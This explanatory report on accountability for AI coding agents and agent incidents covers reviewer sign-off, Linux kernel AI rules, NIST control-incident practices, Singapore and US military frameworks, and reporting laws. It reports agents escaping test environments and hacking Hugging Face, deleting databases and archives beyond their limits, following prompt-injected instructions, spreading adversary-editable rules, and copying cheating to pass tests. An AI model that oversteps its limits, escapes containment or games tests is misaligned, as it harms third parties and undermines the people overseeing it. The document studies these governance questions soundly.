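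A reviewer who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view also loses some independence. For a high-risk change, Marta should first write her own list of what could go wrong, then compare it with the tool's. Ghanem leaves people with three jobs that no second model can take over: deciding what the software should do, answering for it, and stopping it when other checks may have failed. An AI reviewer can check whether only authorised people can open a backup, but someone at the company has to decide whether support staff should be authorised.

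### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person in this position instead protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it.

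One of Elish's examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so pilots who were used to automation had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them ignores the system that put them in that position. An approver who was careless can likewise get more than a fair share of the blame.

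Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee found something similar in offices and clinics. According to SmarterArticles, their 2026 study drew on interviews with 16 American workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. All had regularly used an AI decision-support system for at least three months. They distinguish three roles for the AI.

| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker has to do |
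|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Make the decision and answer for it |
| Arbiter | The AI, for example by refusing a loan | Explain the decision to the customer |
| Manager | The AI sets a default, such as a work schedule | Follow it or justify departing from it |

When the AI was an arbiter, workers had the least authority relative to what they had to answer for. One finance worker said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark", but the worker still had to face the customer. Workers wanted explanations they could pass on, and a way to report circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency. When the AI was a manager, workers could refuse its output, but one participant said choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

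Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and the study did not include the managers who bought the systems or the engineers who built them. The systems supported decisions and were not necessarily agents. But a multi-year field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology, published in *Harvard Business Review* in July, also found workers defending AI decisions they had not made.

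### Whether to name a human for every decision

An article from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group seems to recommend the arrangement that troubled these workers. In the September survey behind it, 21 of the 29 experts thought governance would fail if it treated agents as decision makers, five disagreed and three were neutral. The article advised companies to "Name a human accountable for every decision", a recommendation the experts had not voted on.

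Companies name an approver because courts, regulators and boards need a person to question. One panellist, Simon Chesterman, summed up the alternative as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." The interviews show the opposite danger, that a company can name someone much more easily than it can give that person control. Marta can sign at no cost to the company, but it would have to hire more people to halve her workload.

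The article partly answers this with its next recommendation, which is to govern the whole system, including the developers who built it and the enterprise that deploys it. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent. It also favours strict liability, so that a firm cannot use the agent's apparent reasoning as a defence, and recommends replacing the agent's own explanations with records made automatically at the time. This approach would move attention from Marta to whoever set up the coding agent. But that person might be another junior engineer following orders, so the principle works only if "configure" also covers setting deadlines and staffing.

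A company should not treat a worker's willingness to accept blame as proof that the worker had control. In the experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), when a person and an AI shared responsibility for an error, participants shifted responsibility onto the person, even when they themselves were that person.

The two positions are compatible if different people answer for different things. Marta can answer for how carefully she read a change in the time she had, her manager for how many changes each reviewer gets, and an executive for the rule on what may go out without human review. Naming someone for every decision is unrealistic when an agent makes thousands of small choices a day. Katia Walsh, another panellist, thought treating agents as autonomous might be fine outside high-stakes decisions. For routine choices, it makes more sense to name the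 person who let the agent make them.

### Sign-off in the Linux kernel

Open-source projects face the same problem with fewer paid staff, and the Linux kernel has some of the most detailed rules. Contributors submit changes, called patches, and the maintainer for that part of the kernel accepts or refuses them. Each patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a named contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Maintainers add their own lines when they pass a patch on, so anyone can later see who handled it.

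Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add a Signed-off-by line to a patch, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the patch has to review all the AI-generated code, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility for the patch. An assistant that finds a significant bug should try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and state plainly anything it could not do, but it must never send anything itself.

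The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Under the guidelines, they should also disclose their tools, prompts and how they tested the result. If contributors cannot defend a patch, maintainers may reject it without a detailed review. Kernel maintainers can therefore refuse work that many employees could not, and they have no manager's output target to meet.

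The rules cannot give maintainers more time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes a reviewer who left because "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". Having more than one reviewer is still useful, even for an expert's code. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that in October Torvalds had an AI assistant write, test and review a patch under his direction, and that other reviewers then found a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of two operations.

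The kernel's sign-off also has legal limits. It certifies where code came from, not that the code is safe, and the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty. A user harmed by a bug can find out who signed the patch, but the signature doesn't entitle them to compensation.

### The dispute over labelling AI-written code

Until recently the kernel also required an "Assisted-by" line that named the AI tool and model version. In July Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated a patch, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, that would have shortened this to "LLM", for large language model. Christian Brauner, who wrote the patch, argued that naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. At least one maintainer was already deleting the line.

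In October, about 30 senior Linux kernel developers agreed at a summit to drop the requirement to disclose AI use. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle (about 10%) carried the disclosure label, while one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used AI. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the developer Laurent Pinchart objected, saying the project still needed clear expectations even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that what matters is whether developers understand their code, whatever tools they use.

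By 5 November the kernel's published guidance on AI assistants no longer included the requirement. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but participants at the summit suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, instead of the permanent change history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, complains that nobody will now be able to tell easily whether AI-written code introduced a serious defect.

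That makes it harder for developers to search for similar flaws, but the label was already a poor guide because it appeared on only a tenth of the changes. The kernel depends on thousands of outsiders to declare their tools honestly. A company that runs its own coding agents can record the model and version automatically, so it has no good reason to copy the kernel's decision.

Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, still requires contributors to explain their code and tell the reviewer which AI tool they used and how, according to the policy summary in *Who reviews the patch AI helped write?* (Robertson, 2026).

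An explanation is useful only if it comes from the contributor. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal project involve AI. He says the fixes have improved a lot over the past year, but some contributors paste his review comments into a chatbot and send back its output. These contributors can sign a patch and appear to defend it without understanding it, so a maintainer may need to question them in a live conversation before relying on the signature.

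## Rules and guidance written for agents

A signature helps only when a person sees an agent's work before it takes effect. Many agents act before anyone sees their work, and anyone they harm then depends on the agent's operator to explain what happened. In 2026 governments began writing guidance and laws for this situation. These define an incident more precisely than the older frameworks do and describe who should be told about it. But most of the guidance is voluntary, and the binding rules apply mainly to the largest AI developers.

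### The October 2026 key practices

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate agents. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

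The three agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI", the term used in earlier documents. Johnson describes SI as the federal government's preferred term. In the practices, an "SI agent" is a generative model with software that gives it tools. The term covers the same kind of system as "AI agent" and does not mean that the system is more intelligent than people.

It is less clear who should follow the practices. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to deployers. In its press release, NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses SI to adopt them. A web-hosting company with one clean-up agent could reasonably ignore the practices if it relied on the agencies' description of the intended audience, but not if it relied on the press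 release.

Several of the practices are about management. A company should decide in advance what counts as an incident and how to score its severity, rehearse its response, including the reporting, and work with independent auditors. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have briefed them on the risks. This recommendation fits what went wrong at OpenAI, where early warnings did not reach the people who could have acted on them. An executive who had to approve the July restart would at least have had a reason to ask about those warnings, and investigators would know whom to question.

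The advice on auditors is more open to dispute. According to Johnson, critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use more established security firms. A security firm might be better at investigating a break-in, but the research groups know more about why a model behaves as it does, and neither can punish a company that invites it to investigate.

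### Instructed and uninstructed acts

The practices apply to "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and those actions compromise explicit or implicit limits that the operator had set on the task or on human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which the agent is the source of the trouble, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The same event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems. A control incident can also involve an unauthorised payment, an unwanted message to a stranger or the movement of a machine.

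Applying the definition to the cases discussed earlier gives mixed results.

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet in May | Yes | They went beyond the limits of the test, whether or not they harmed anyone |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Nobody directed them to leave the test environment |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | Yes | It broke an explicit code freeze |
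| The clean-up agent deletes a customer's archive | Arguable | It had permission, but the company presumably expected it to spare files that customers needed |
| An assistant removes a gym-goer from a waiting list | Arguable | The user had not approved it, but the act may be too minor to be "significant" |
| A hidden instruction leads the clean-up agent to delete the archive | No | An attacker directed the act |

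The definition is most useful for the events in May. Under it, OpenAI already had an incident to score and investigate, whereas under many other definitions the company would have had nothing to report until an outsider suffered damage. The practices also cover near-misses, which are events that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Regulators have good reason to want records of near-misses, because a company that keeps them will find it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Companies may have an incentive not to keep them for the same reason.

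The exclusion of attacks causes more difficulty. A customer who loses an archive suffers the same harm whether the agent misjudged the folder or obeyed an instruction hidden in a file. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the second case as instructed, so its main cause is the hidden instruction rather than the agent's own conduct. Engineers need this distinction because the two cases need different fixes. But establishing which one happened can take weeks, since a planted instruction may have been in the agent's memory since an earlier session. A company that waited for the answer before telling anyone would leave the customer uninformed for no good reason.

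NSA's press release describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. The hidden instruction would probably count under this description, because the user never intended the deletion, but the events in May might not, because they may have had no impact outside the company. The wording in the practices is better for prevention, but the press release's wording is better for deciding whom to notify, because it is closer to what matters to a victim.

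An agent's act is even harder to classify as instructed or uninstructed when another agent influenced it. In the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, an outsider persuaded one agent to adopt rules that the outsider could edit, and that agent shared them with a second. If the second agent had then removed somebody from a chat server, an investigator could have traced the removal to an adversary and called it instructed. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a teammate's cheating. Vaid had planted the first cheat, but agents could also copy cheating in a company with no adversary. The copying would then be uninstructed, even though another agent's example had caused it.

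"Uninstructed" also has no bearing on fault. It means that nobody directed the act, but a company can still have been careless, for instance by giving an agent far more access than it needs. Companies might use the official term as an excuse. A court told that an intrusion was "an uninstructed action" should still ask who set the permissions and who ignored the alerts.

### What victims can expect

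The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Earlier in the process, a company should set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents or send information. Together, these steps cover injured parties more fully than the SSDF does, since the SSDF is mainly about the security of a company's own software.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The Hugging Face intrusion supports this criticism. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, so a reporting channel at OpenAI would have been of little use in the first few days. Hugging Face would have had to contact every large AI laboratory, and each would have had to search its records at a stranger's request. A single public contact point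 that passed such requests to all the laboratories would work better.

The practices are also voluntary, so a victim cannot enforce them. A laboratory that finds traces of its agent on a small company's server and doesn't tell the company has gone against the guidance, but it may not have broken any law. Laboratories can also tell victims only about incidents they have noticed. Johnson reports that many of the laboratories' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

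NIST writes standards and cannot create a right to compensation. The practices may still help victims in court, as other published guidance can, as evidence of what a careful laboratory would have done after October 2026. They would be weaker evidence against OpenAI for its conduct in July, because a court should not judge a company by advice that did not yet exist.

NIST had begun working towards this guidance before the intrusion. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop on 14 May, quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident response plans in government and business. NIST's slides from the same day, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting, which companies sometimes treat as the same thing. Information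 sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated public authority about a particular event.

A laboratory that describes an escape to its competitors may help them avoid one, but they have no authority to judge its conduct. A regulator is closer to the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability, provided it can question the laboratory and impose a penalty. Telling the victim is a separate task, and a company could report thoroughly to both competitors and regulators while leaving Hugging Face to work out what happened from its own logs.

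NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the workshop's report, lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. So as of November 2026, NIST still regarded the division of responsibility as unsettled. It also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, which far more companies use than train frontier models.

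### NIST's other work on agents

In January 2026 NIST issued a request for information on the security of AI agents, with comments due in March. The request covered agents that attackers hijack and agents that do harm without any attacker, for example by pursuing a goal in a way nobody wanted. That scope was broader than much security guidance, including most of OWASP's list for agents, but a request for information creates no duties.

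The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February. It supports industry-written standards and open protocols for communication between agents, and it includes research on agent security and identity. The identity work is the most relevant to accountability, because a victim cannot question anyone until someone connects the agent to its owner. That work has so far produced a concept paper and a summary of the comments on it.

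NIST's control overlays could affect ordinary companies sooner. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to a particular situation. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and many businesses follow it by choice. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for organisations that use a single agent and another for those that use several together. It started with predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications, and published an annotated outline of that overlay in January 2026. It left the two agent overlays for later.

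Control AC-2, for example, requires an organisation to assign managers for the accounts on its systems. If the overlay for single agents applied this to the clean-up agent's account, the hosting company would have to name the account's manager, who would be an obvious person to ask why the agent could delete customers' folders. The catalogue already has hundreds of controls, and an agency's auditors check them, so adapting a few may achieve more than a new document that nobody has to follow.

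### How Singapore divides the duties

Singapore's IMDA published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four parts cover limiting an agent's risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

IMDA divides duties inside the organisation among four groups. Senior decision makers decide which goals the organisation may use agents for and set the overall rules. Product teams design, test and monitor each agent. The security team sets protective measures and tests them, and users have to follow the organisation's policies when they give an agent work.

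Under this division, the hosting company's executives would have to explain why they let the agent that deleted the archive work on customers' storage at all. The product team would answer for letting the agent delete folders without approval, and the security team for failing to challenge that permission. The administrator who typed the instruction would answer only for its wording and for ignoring any rules about using the agent. This is fairer than blaming the administrator for everything, and it lets an investigator question several people about their own decisions.

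One weakness of this division is that each group can blame another. The product team may say that the security team approved the permission, while the security team may say that nobody told it customers' folders were involved. IMDA describes the groups' duties in general terms, so the company has to write down who makes each decision for each agent. A short list is enough for one clean-up agent, but a company with several hundred agents will need to keep the list up to date as staff and permissions change.

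IMDA recommends using contracts to settle responsibilities with outside suppliers, including model developers and tool makers. A small firm that has to accept a developer's standard terms will have little say in how those responsibilities are divided.

IMDA also recommends checking whether human approval still works in practice, since people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. It advises organisations to tell users what an agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions. That would help the user of a gym-booking assistant, but the customer who lost a place on the waiting list was not a user and might never learn that such a contact existed.

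### Who answers for agents' code in the US military

The US defence department, which now also calls itself the Department of War (DoW), has published guidance for teams that use agents to build its software. *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* holds whoever reviews and approves AI-generated work accountable for it. OWASP's advice on AI coding has almost the same rule, but the department adds two things.

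One scale has six levels for what an agent may do. A team chooses the level for each task, so an engineer can let an agent run tests but only give advice on a sensitive change.

| Level | What the agent may do | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give advice | Decides and does the work |
| 1 | Draft code or text | Reviews it and makes the change |
| 2 | Propose a specific change with a test plan | Approves or rejects it |
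| 3 | Run commands inside a restricted environment | Monitors the work and can reverse it |
| 4 | Submit a change for merging | Decides whether to merge |
| 5 | Merge and release changes alone | Watches for problems and handles exceptions |

DoW recommends levels 1 and 2 for general use, and level 0 or 1 as a starting point for teams whose systems hold more sensitive data. Level 5 requires formal governance and an executive's authorisation. A working group is reviewing the scale, so the levels may change.

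The scale is useful after an accident because somebody chose the agent's level beforehand. If an agent working at level 3 damages a system, an investigator can ask who chose that level and whether they defined the limits and the method of reversing the work, as the guidance requires. The department also wants teams to keep an agent's standing instructions under version control, which preserves every earlier version and the name of whoever changed it. An investigator could then see which instructions the agent had on the day of the accident.

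The other addition concerns contractors, who write much of the military's software. DoW states that the chain of accountability runs through government contracting officers, programme managers and technical leads, not the individual contractor's developer. Suppose the hosting company builds a storage system for an army base, and Marta, its engineer, approves a flawed change that an agent wrote. Accountability would run through those officials rather than Marta, who would be accountable under the general rule. DoW therefore advises each programme to specify which approvals only a government employee may give, instead of leaving them to the nearest available technical reviewer.

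This partly protects people like Marta from being blamed for conditions they did not set. A government programme manager can change a deadline or refuse a delivery, which she cannot. But the official with that authority may know much less about the code than she does. The best solution is probably to require two approvals. Marta would confirm that she has understood the change, and the official would confirm that Marta had enough time and accept the remaining risk.

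DoW says that reviewers who cannot keep up with what agents produce provide "compliance theater, not assurance". It recommends that teams monitor how much they review compared with how much the agents produce. The guidance does not set a ratio at which a team has to stop, so a manager under pressure could let the ratio get worse for months without breaking any rule.

The department accepts that nobody can approve every action taken by a large group of agents. It says a person should instead define the expected outcome and the conditions for stopping, then judge what the group produces. This is realistic, but a good result can conceal bad conduct. Many of the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated to pass the visible tests, and a leader who looked only at the test results would have missed it.

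### Who has to report an incident

Reporting laws make some of this advice mandatory. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for powerful general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and public benefits.

The comparison also includes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a planned American rule for critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, because both may apply to companies that only use agents. The American rule falls under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA, and SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gives its deadlines.

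| Law | Who must report | What | How soon | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
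| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's provider | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider; a deployer must alert the provider and the authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by each member state |
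| CIRCIA rule (not final) | Critical infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Subpoena, then court action |
| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | Breaches likely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours | Up to 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, similar to California's and New York's. It also takes effect in January 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could find incidents that a company had missed or misclassified, which a reporting requirement alone cannot uncover.

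California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of a model or loss of control over one, but only if somebody is injured or killed. Finally, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

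The Hugging Face intrusion, the best-known agent incident, might not fit any of these categories, which suggests the law will miss most smaller ones. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Prosecutors could try the last category, since the test was meant to measure hacking skill rather than deception. They would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

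Shorter deadlines would not have helped Hugging Face either, because they start only when a developer knows what has happened. An internal alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents on 19 July. If all the rules had applied and the clock had started that day, New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended on 22 July. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have ended on 24 July, and California's 15 days would have ended on 3 August. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before any of these deadlines.

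The reports would also have gone to officials. California exempts the reports from its public records law, for understandable security reasons, so a victim could not obtain a copy on request. The state must, however, let members of the public report critical safety incidents. A company like Hugging Face could therefore file a report, although the official who receives it may be no better at identifying the agent.

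The American fines are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year, and less for a larger one. The European maximum of 3% is a more serious threat, but only if the Act applies to incidents during internal testing, which is still disputed.

### Whether an ordinary deployer has to report

The hosting company has not trained a frontier model, so the three state laws do not require it to report anything its agent does. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also fall on the model's developer. The company's clean-up agent is not a high-risk system, because tidying servers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include decisions on public assistance, such as a benefits office's agent closing a family's claim. But EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main duties for such uses until December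 2027.

CIRCIA may apply more widely, because many energy companies, hospitals and banks will use agents without ever training a model. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, though CISA had expected to finish it in September. CISA has expanded its incident form to include details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Those categories suit an agent that breaks into a network but fit poorly when an agent uses its proper permissions to delete the wrong files. It is unclear whether a company would have to report such a deletion as a cyber incident.

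Data protection law is the most likely to apply to an ordinary deployer. Under the GDPR, a security failure that leads to accidental loss of personal data, or unauthorised access to it, is a breach. The Portuguese hosting company that lost Inês's family photographs might therefore have to notify the regulator within 72 hours, and would have to tell her directly if the loss created a high risk to her rights. The flaw in the backup button, which let customers open one another's files, would be an even clearer case. These rules apply whether an agent or a person caused the loss, and whether or not anyone instructed it, so the company would not need to settle those questions before notifying anyone.

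This protection covers only personal data, so the GDPR would not apply if the agent had ordered 400 useless laptops or sent a supplier ten times what the company owed. The gym assistant's supplier would probably have no duty to tell anyone about the lost place on the waiting list, and the customer might learn of it only on arriving for the class.
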